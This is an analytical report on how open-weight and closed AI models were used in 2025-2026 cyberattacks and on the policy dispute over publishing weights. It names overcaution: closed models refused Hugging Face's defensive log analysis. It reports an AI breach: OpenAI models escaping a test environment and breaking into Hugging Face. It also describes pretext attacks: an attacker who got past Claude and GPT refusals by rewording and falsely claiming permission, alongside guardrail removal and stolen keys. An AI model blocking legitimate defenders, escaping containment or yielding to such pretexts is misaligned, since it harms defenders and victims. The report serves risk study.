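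Estimates of the cost of a single attack vary widely. AISI allowed models 100 million tokens for each attempt at a cyber range, and estimated that that much use of GLM-5.2 would cost $46 at the developer's advertised prices. Tom's Hardware calculated that generating 100 million tokens with GLM-5.3 on rented chips, at 100 tokens a second, would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422, about 180 times as much.

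The $8,422 figure is for a machine that writes only one stream of text at a time. A commercial host splits the cost among many customers served at once, and much of the text an agent processes is input, which is faster to read than output is to write. An attacker who kept several agents busy on one rented machine would pay well below that figure for each. But the $46 price is for a service whose operator can watch for abuse and close the account. Someone who wants an unmonitored copy without guardrails has to pay for the whole machine or find a host willing to run it.

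Tom's Hardware concludes that cost may be the biggest hurdle for would-be attackers. That is plausible for a teenager at home but much less so for an organised group, because renting eight chips for a full day costs about $730. Renting also leaves a payment record with the company that owns the machines, although that company would not normally see what its customer asks the model.

Some open models are much cheaper to use. At its developer's advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost an estimated $1.19 per range attempt, but it got less far than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3-Flash, the cheaper version of Z.ai's model, wrote the $20.40 Chrome exploit.

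## 2025 to 2026: What recorded attacks show about the role of open models

Attackers were using open-weight models before GLM-5.3 appeared, mostly for work much simpler than breaking into a browser. The published cases from July 2025 onwards involve government spies, extortion gangs and at least one near-beginner. Such attackers can use a model with its guardrails removed, use an open model as released if it doesn't refuse their requests, or get help from a closed model such as Claude by claiming a lawful purpose.

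It also matters whether the model ran on a hosted service, which can close an abuser's account, or on the attacker's own machine. Published accounts of attacks usually name the model, sometimes show where it ran, and hardly ever show whether anyone had altered its weights.

### LameHug and a hosted Qwen model

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. LameHug contained plain-language descriptions of what to do on an infected computer. It sent these to a Qwen model and ran the commands that came back, whereas most malware carries out commands written in advance. CERT-UA linked LameHug, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

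The attackers used an ordinary Qwen coding model through Hugging Face's online service. They did not need to remove its guardrails, because they were asking for commands that collect information about a computer and copy documents, which system administrators also use. A closed model would probably have supplied the same commands. Since the malware depended on a hosted service, Hugging Face could in principle block its access.

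### Why Chinese groups chose DeepSeek

In August 2026, the Taiwanese security research firm TeamT5 told reporters that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malware. NDTV reports that the firm had obtained scripts and logs from several groups. One group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write exploits. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that TeamT5 thought was probably DeepSeek.

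DeepSeek was not the most capable Chinese model. TeamT5 had yet to record an attack using Kimi K3, and believed hackers found it too expensive to run. Charles Li, the firm's chief analyst, described DeepSeek as "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", and said Western models were highly sought after but their guardrails took much more effort to get around. His description of DeepSeek's guardrails is consistent with its models' poor results in jailbreak tests.

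This is good evidence that weak refusals and low prices influence which model attackers pick. It also suggests that these groups had little reason to remove refusals, since they had chosen a model that seldom refused. Hackers also valued being able to customise DeepSeek, which could include removing its refusals, but TeamT5 did not describe them doing so. It is unclear whether the groups ran their own copies or used DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

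The doubling of attacks is weaker evidence about AI's effect, because a firm can't tell from the count alone how many would have happened without AI.

### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

On 17 October 2026 a Chinese-linked espionage group, which the US security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, began using AI agents on a much larger scale. Over 11 days, the group directed them against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms providers, and US defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. CrowdStrike counted 19 American organisations among the targets, National Law Review reports.

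The agents worked through ARTEX, a free program originally meant for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems to find weak points. iTnews describes ARTEX as a harness, software that gives a language model tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users can connect it to models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or to any service that works with OpenAI's programming interface. Vapor Panda connected it mainly to DeepSeek, but also to a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

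Reports of the campaign give three different numbers for its victims, the largest of which is the more than 200 organisations that the group targeted. CrowdStrike judged that about 140 of them, or 70%, had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That total is an estimate, because it combines confirmed break-ins with cases where the company had only moderate confidence that an attack had succeeded. For nine organisations, CrowdStrike also confirmed what the attackers did after getting in, including installing a backdoor (hidden access that lets them return), so nine is a minimum for serious intrusions.

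A person still directed the agents, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave them instructions in Chinese at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator also supplied data taken from the body's mail server in 2022, including keys that had apparently not changed since. The agents mainly added speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a hacker typing by hand might issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

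In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. In its own tests, AISI had estimated that 100 million tokens of DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. At that rate, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $17. Vapor Panda may have used another version of DeepSeek and paid a different price, but even ten times that amount would be trivial for an intelligence service.

The group may have avoided that bill by running models on its own equipment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. In its published findings, CrowdStrike does not establish where the model ran or describe it as stripped of its guardrails. Much of the work would also have looked like legitimate penetration testing to a model, as CAISI's exploit-development tasks apparently did to GLM-5.2.

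### The rise in automated attacks

Vapor Panda's campaign was one of three prominent ARTEX campaigns that researchers described that October. Microsoft linked the second to another China-aligned group, Storm-0940, which broke into the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The FBI said the breach exposed the systems of more than 2,250 of the service's customers, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX*. CrowdStrike attributed the third, against South Korean financial institutions, to someone in China who was probably acting alone. The FBI said about 67,000 people had data stolen in that campaign.

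These cases are evidence about automated hacking, but not necessarily about open models, because ARTEX works with so many models. Its developer withdrew the code in October after learning of the misuse, but copies continued to circulate. By early November the FBI had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining programs such as ARTEX with cheap, efficient open models or with access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some attacks broke into systems or put services out of action. They mostly exploited basic mistakes, such as default passwords and badly configured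 systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Attackers don't need the best available model to find such mistakes, and low running costs let them try many targets.

The NCSC did not publish a breakdown between open models and resold access. Three weeks earlier, it had described Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models to suit their intelligence needs, as reported in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. This is the closest any official finding comes to showing attackers removing safeguards, because retraining can weaken refusals. But the NCSC described it as a way to avoid the work of building a model, and did not mention refusals. In 2025 it had forecast that most groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models in this way.

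Google found more direct evidence of private use. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's investigators discovered an exposed server with a program that analyzed newly published software patches, identified the flaw each one fixed, then wrote and launched an attack without human involvement. The program was connected to several leading models and several local ones, which run on the user's own equipment. The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

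Shortly before this, a Google researcher had told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. Both statements can be true if the server automated only part of an operation and a person still chose the targets and used what the program stole. Google's description doesn't establish which tasks the local models performed or whether anyone had removed their safety guardrails.

### Attackers who used Claude and ChatGPT

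Closed models appear in many of the best-documented attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The research group OALABS received a copy of the files he had left on a server he was using for attacks. Many of his requests were vague, and Claude filled in the missing technical steps.

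The hacker told the models that he was carrying out authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he softened the wording, repeated that he had permission and got the help he wanted. His success with two closed models shows that he did not need a model with its guardrails removed. Uren argues that the hacker could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer, though this is a judgement rather than a test result.

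Other attackers used the same pretext. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 had asked Claude to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's network, posing as an engineer running security tests. According to Anthropic, Chinese state-backed hackers tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organisations in September 2025. CyCraft, another security company, found screenshots in which employees of a Chinese hacking-software business asked ChatGPT, without such a pretext, to help them read a stolen message database.

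In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described a French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid AI service, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, also used Claude. In one attack, they reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They also ran some of their attacks on keys stolen from victims.

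Criminals pay for access to leading and jailbroken models. Google found underground shops selling it for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Anthropic found a group that advertised discounted Claude access but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Such businesses would have had fewer customers if free open models had met every criminal's needs.

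Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models required considerable expertise and computing power. He said this in July, before the surge in ARTEX attacks. Hosted open models also avoid much of the difficulty he described, since someone else supplies the hardware.

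Many attackers use more than one kind of model. OpenAI found groups using ChatGPT alongside Claude or DeepSeek, according to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*. A closed model's refusal might therefore only delay them until they ask another model the same question. Similarly, an account ban can end one part of an operation while the rest continues elsewhere.

### Terrorism and other violence

There is very little public evidence of violent people using models stripped of their guardrails. WYSU reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the exchange took place, identified the model or connected the exchange to a plot. The participant may have used a stripped open-weight model, a jailbroken chatbot or no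 AI at all.

The same report notes that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails intact to plan mass violence. The established cases of violent misuse so far involve these mainstream services. The evidence on models with their guardrails removed is limited to one person's boast and tests of what the models will answer.

There is slightly more evidence of other misuse. Users of several accounts on the social network X said they had used stripped models to make pornography. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another user recommended a removal tool. The exchange does not show whether the person ever removed the guardrails or made a call.

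### Why the record is lopsided

AI companies can see misuse only on their own services, so the published record probably overstates the share of attacks that involve closed models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers use closed services and another 1,000 use private copies of open models, and that investigators discover 20% of the first group and 1% of the second. Closed models would then account for 200 of the 210 known cases, or about 95%, even though only half the attackers used them.

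Providers' records are selective too. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts banned by Anthropic, only part of that year's total, chosen because they had enough detail to classify the techniques involved. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year, though the paper acknowledges that better detection may account for part of the rise. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September report are notable rather than typical.

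Investigators usually learn about private use when an attacker makes a mistake. Google found an exposed server, and CyCraft found thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. The hacker described by OALABS, who used closed models, was just as careless. A disciplined group would leave much less evidence, so amateurs are probably overrepresented in the known cases.

Investigators can learn little from victims' computers about which model the attackers used. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, investigated an AI-assisted campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. It found that the planning happened entirely on the attackers' side and that the infected machines received only familiar hacking commands. Those commands look the same whether they come from Claude, DeepSeek or a copy of Qwen with its guardrails removed. Even a log that names DeepSeek may not show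 whether someone had edited the weights.

In June 2025 the security writer Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that attackers would be running their own models within a year and that outsiders would no longer learn about them from providers' reports. This had only partly happened by late 2026, when attackers had local models but many still used services whose providers could observe them.

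### How often removal mattered

The table sets out the main cases by the model used, where it ran and whether anyone had removed its refusals.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Qwen | Hugging Face's service | None |
| Groups tracked by TeamT5 | Mainly DeepSeek | Unclear | None |
| Vapor Panda | Mainly DeepSeek | Unclear | None |
| Server found by Google | Several leading and local models | Online services and private machines | None |
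| Russian groups described by the NCSC | Retrained open models | Unclear | Possible, but not reported |
| Hacker studied by OALABS | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Closed services | None: he claimed to have permission |
| Slime22 | Claude | Closed service | None: it posed as a security tester |
| Pro-ISIS chat user | Unidentified | Unclear | The user's own unverified claim |

The published evidence does not show that any confirmed intrusion in the table depended on a model stripped of its guardrails. Weak refusals and low prices both attracted the groups that TeamT5 followed, and the NCSC partly attributes the wider increase to cheap models. Criminals have bought chatbots sold as unrestricted, from WormGPT onwards, but no one has traced a major attack to one.

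Removing guardrails may add little for hackers, because their requests so often resemble those of defenders. Falsely claiming to have permission was enough to get help from models with much stronger safeguards than DeepSeek's. Requests about explosives are harder to disguise, and the models in Tech Against Terrorism's test refused about 80% of them. A model without guardrails would make a bigger difference there, but the only record of such use is an unverified claim.

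The record also contains little evidence about the strongest open models. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about three months when the NCSC issued its November assessment, and most of the attacks investigators had described by then used older or unidentified models. An ARTEX user could switch to a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 just by connecting the program to it, and the victim would see the same kinds of commands as before.

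## July to October 2026: The dispute over publishing the weights of capable models

In July 2026 US officials were considering action against Chinese open-weight models, and American AI companies disagreed publicly about the risks of publishing weights. Kimi K3 prompted both by coming close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese laboratories over "distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs.

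On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open weights. More than 70 companies signed within days. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft later put the number above 270.

### The letter and the Hugging Face break-in

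The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They said closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas anyone can examine published weights, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also argued that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Their economic argument was that open weights let a business avoid depending on one supplier, keep control of its data and use a cheaper model where a leading one isn't necessary.

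Hugging Face had supplied an example the week before. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI agents that broke into its servers left a log of more than 17,000 events. Investigators wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from the log and identify which credentials the intruders had touched. The closed models they tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, so the log and the credentials in it never left the company, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

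Hugging Face used the version that Z.ai had published, not a copy with the refusals removed, so the episode is an argument for open weights but not for removing refusals. Hugging Face wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". When it published its account, it did not know which model had attacked it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. This supports the signatories' warning that closed models can fail badly.

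Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Hugging Face hosts the files. The signatories also included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers had documented attacks that targeted or used AI models.

OpenAI's position was less clear. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as wary of open weights. A day later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI signed the letter that weekend. The company mainly sells closed models but had also published gpt-oss, and the letter didn't commit it to publishing anything else.

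### The case for limits

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model.

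Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted testing to settle the question.

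Amodei later responded to the argument about competition too. In remarks Fortune (2026) published in August, he said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing power, and that open models only partly solve this because they need the same computing power.

Amodei denied that he wanted to protect Anthropic's business, but the company sells closed models and would benefit from tests or chip controls that slow its rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape safety rules to keep competitors out. Having a government institute run the tests would partly address that objection, depending on who sets the pass mark.

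The non-profit SaferAI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both harmful and legitimate uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable model is not necessarily the riskiest.

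SaferAI's result fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 usually refused cyber requests with a stated malicious purpose but complied with technical tasks that didn't state one. However, CBS News names Claude Opus and Claude Fable among the models that blocked Hugging Face's investigators, so a high refusal rate on security tasks can mean that a model obstructs attackers, defenders or both.

In mid-August, Brockman warned in *The Defender's Window* that open models with hacking abilities only months behind those of the best models were already available. He wrote that the next one, due at the end of the month, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3. He urged companies to give their security staff AI agents immediately and fix what the agents found before attackers had equally good tools. He did not ask for limits on publication. He admitted that OpenAI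 had underestimated its own models' hacking ability.

OpenAI sells such agents, though Brockman also told readers to consider competitors' products. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that, a few weeks before the post, it had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

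### Hadley's proposal to test removal first

Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, takes a position between the two camps. He considers open models among the most valuable developments in AI, because they let organisations and governments run capable systems privately and under their own laws. But he wants developers to try to remove the refusals from their own models before release and publish the results. If the attempt succeeds and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer should limit the release or cancel it. He also wants companies that host models to check customers who run models without refusals on a large scale.

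Hadley wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss comes close, since its researchers removed the model's refusals and then measured what it could do. The measurement is more informative than the removal, because almost every model, including harmless ones, would fail a test of removal alone. Hadley's rule would therefore depend mostly on how much capability is too much, which he doesn't specify. His organisation also builds the kind of benchmark he wants developers to use.

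### How much one release adds

Defenders of open release can point out that attackers already get help from closed models. The hacker in the OALABS case did so by claiming he had permission. If closed models are that easy to misuse, releasing another open model may add little risk.

However, the jailbreaks that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude in Anthropic's tests. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, but acknowledged that defenders could use it too. A provider can also ban someone who gets past a closed model's refusals, although the OALABS case shows that this doesn't always happen in time.

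The answer also depends on what a developer compares its model with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, rates the effect of Beam, a new model, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. For biology, the developer compared Beam with 12 open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. This is a sensible way to find out what an attacker would gain from Beam, but it can't show whether publishing GLM-5.3 was a mistake. Including GLM-5.3 in the comparison also makes later models look less dangerous.

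In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticized the gpt-oss release, calling OpenAI's standard "a moving target" that the company applied without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the target can move. Suppose a rule lets a developer publish a model if it gives attackers at most 5% more help than the best existing open model. If 12 releases in a row each add exactly 5%, the total is:

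1.05¹² ≈ 1.80

Every release passes, yet attackers end up with 80% more help than at the start. If the rule compared each model with the original level instead, the second release would fail, at about 10% above that level. But a fixed baseline could block a model that adds nothing new, even though nobody can recall the equally capable models already in circulation.

An experiment could measure the marginal risk by randomly assigning people of similar skill to a stripped open model, a closed service with its filters and bans working, or older tools and a search engine. Researchers would compare how many people in each group completed a realistic but harmless task, and how long they took. If people using the closed service did nearly as well as those with the stripped model, the argument from jailbreaks would be strong. How much extra risk to accept for cheaper and more private AI would still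 be a political judgement.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find a flaw, but the defender then has to fix it. Brockman used a publicly available OpenAI model to check his own website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. But a personal site has one owner and few parts. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people for a security sprint on its own systems, according to its *The defender's window is closing*.

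Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. GLM-5.3-Flash needed eight hours to turn published information about Chrome flaws into a working exploit. Anyone who takes longer than that to install an update is exposed, however quickly Google wrote it. Many of the attacks the NCSC described in November exploited default passwords, which organisations could have changed without AI.

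Defenders also have advantages, since they can examine private source code and fix a flaw before anyone else knows of it. Brockman expects AI to write much more secure programs and to prove mathematically that some of them are free of certain flaws, which could favour defenders in the long run. Those programs could take years to reach old equipment in hospitals and factories.

Researchers could measure whether attackers or defenders gain more by recording three dates for each serious flaw: when the fix came out, when the first attack occurred and when most users had installed the fix. If attacks followed fixes sooner once GLM-5.3 was released, but installation didn't speed up as much, attackers gained more. The rise in attacks in autumn 2026 suggests they did, but it is weak evidence because nobody counts the break-ins that defenders prevented with the same models.

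Amodei's main counterexample comes from biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for developing Covid-19 vaccines. Software companies, by contrast, can send out a fix overnight, so a finding that open models help defenders in cybersecurity would not show that they also help defenders in biology.

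It is also uncertain whether a model can give that much help in practice, since most tests use written questions rather than laboratory work. Biology is the field best suited to data filtering, so Amodei's example supports filtering and testing more than it supports keeping all capable models closed.

### What restraint by one developer achieves

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, and by the end of August anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability. Withholding it therefore delayed public access to such ability by a little over four months. That is close to CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag, but Barry, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

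The value of those months depends on how fast people fix things. Suppose that defenders learn of a set of flaws when the closed model appears, and that they fix half of the remaining ones in every period of *h* months. After *t* months, the share still open is:

0.5^(t/h)

The table gives the result for leads of four and seven months. The repair speeds are invented.

| Time to fix half the flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
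|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A head start of this length is very useful for a browser that updates itself, but much less useful for a factory that replaces its control systems once a decade. It helps only if defenders get access to the withheld model, as the organisations in Anthropic's early-access programme did.

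Holding back a model delays attackers only if it is more capable than the models already available. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 may have had some effect, because no other open model was as good at hacking, but that effect could last only two weeks.

Restrictions in one country also don't stop developers elsewhere from releasing models. In June the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The restriction didn't prevent that release, though it didn't cause it either, since Z.ai must have trained the model well before then. The letter's signatories warned that limits on American open models would push innovation overseas.

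China has an interest in that outcome. CNA reports that Beijing promotes open models as an alternative to American technology, and that the Hugging Face episode increased demand for GLM-5.2. Shares in Z.ai had risen nearly ninefold since January.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that China's government would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. He also argues that distillation lets Chinese laboratories stay within a few months of American ones despite having fewer good chips. If he is right, their lag should grow when American companies block distillation or the government tightens chip controls. If it does not, withholding models will still provide only a few months' delay.

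### Trusted access as a substitute

Under trusted access, a company gives vetted security workers a closed model with fewer restrictions and keeps the safeguards on for everyone else. OpenAI presents it as a middle course between unrestricted release and limiting the strongest hacking abilities to a few selected organisations. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told reporters that the lesson of the Hugging Face break-in was similar: American companies should control who gets which abilities instead of dropping their safeguards.

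OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its programme by 21 July, five days after the company disclosed the break-in. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have avoided the refusals. Brockman now advises organisations to apply before an emergency. But using GLM-5.2 also let Hugging Face keep the log in-house. Even with approval, it would have had to send stolen credentials and details of its systems to an outside company, possibly to OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack.

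A vetted user can also lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse, as customers of Claude Fable 5 did in June, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objects that all defenders need powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". His company depends on open models, but small businesses and foreign organisations could indeed find it harder to get approval than a well-known American company. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, argues that safeguards that restrict legitimate work put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models elsewhere.

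Vetting doesn't remove the risk of misuse either. Criminals already use stolen keys to Claude to run attacks, and a key to a less restricted model would be more useful to them. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers could give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. A hospital or security team could then keep its data private, but a leaked copy would be as impossible to recall as a public release.

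Trusted access could replace open weights for much defensive security work, where the dispute over hacking ability is sharpest. It would do little for people who want to adapt a model to a neglected language, study its internal workings or run it cheaply. Those users often don't need advanced hacking skills in a model, so developers could offer trusted access to the strongest models and still publish weaker ones.

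How well these programmes work for defenders can be measured by how long approval takes, how many applicants fail, how often the model still refuses legitimate work and how many approved accounts turn out to be malicious. The companies that run the programmes hold most of this information. Better figures would not settle whether a few private companies, under pressure from one government, should decide who counts as a defender.

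## August to December 2026: Developers and governments change how weights are released

While American companies argued over the open letter, Chinese developers began releasing their strongest models more cautiously. Between August and November 2026, Z.ai held back a model's weights for two weeks, Moonshot and the technology company Tencent reduced their models' hacking ability before release, and Alibaba introduced a flagship model without publishing its weights. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls that would cover the largest models.

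Before release, a developer can choose what a model learns, warn defenders, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Once the weights are published, only a company that hosts the model can check its users and filter their requests.

### In training: Moonshot and Tencent reduce hacking ability

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company had removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for succeeding. The company kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

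Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the internal test uses recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and in two widely used programs that run JavaScript. The published scores are all consistent with a test of 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
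|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the precautions | 90.5% | 19 |

The drop from 90.5% to 81.0% is small beside the improvement over K3. The share of that improvement that filtering prevented is:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

About five sixths of the gain in hacking ability therefore remained. The drop is uncertain because it amounts to only two tasks on a 21-task test. If filtering had no effect and the two versions differed on exactly two tasks, both differences would favour the unfiltered version one time in four. The released model's ten-task lead over K3 is much too large to be explained by chance.

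Moonshot attributed the growth in hacking ability to security material in the training text and security exercises in reinforcement learning. Its own comparison suggests that these explain only a small part of the growth, and that general skill probably explains more. Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line, rose from 13% for K3 to 65.7% for K3.1 Pro.

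Moonshot also started filtering late. It built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from mid-training (a stage that follows the main training run) and from reinforcement learning. Anything K3 had already learned about security could carry over to K3.1 Pro. The Deep Ignorance researchers, by contrast, filtered their biology data from the start of training.

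Even so, abliteration alone wouldn't restore the missing ability, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much of it further training would restore. The work would be expensive because K3.1 Pro is so large. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even in a heavily compressed format, too much for the eight-chip machine that can run GLM-5.3.

Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier also depends on which frontier it means. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article from a Chinese technology news site, reproduces the company's results on two public benchmarks for building exploits:

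| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 15.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |

K3.1 Pro stayed behind the closed American models, as Moonshot intended, but it clearly passed GLM-5.3, the leading open model in September. Even the filtered release therefore gave people who want a private copy a better hacking model than before.

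Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it released in November. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that the company reduced the model's cyber functions before release, but they give no before-and-after scores, so the size of the reduction is unclear. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a point where they could do real harm. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called removing offensive material from training "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but said no current method could eliminate the risk.

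### Before release: Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay in this way before. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

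In the meantime, Z.ai gave a small group of partners early access and planned to offer the most sensitive security functions only to verified users. This restriction works only on Z.ai's own service, and Axios reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

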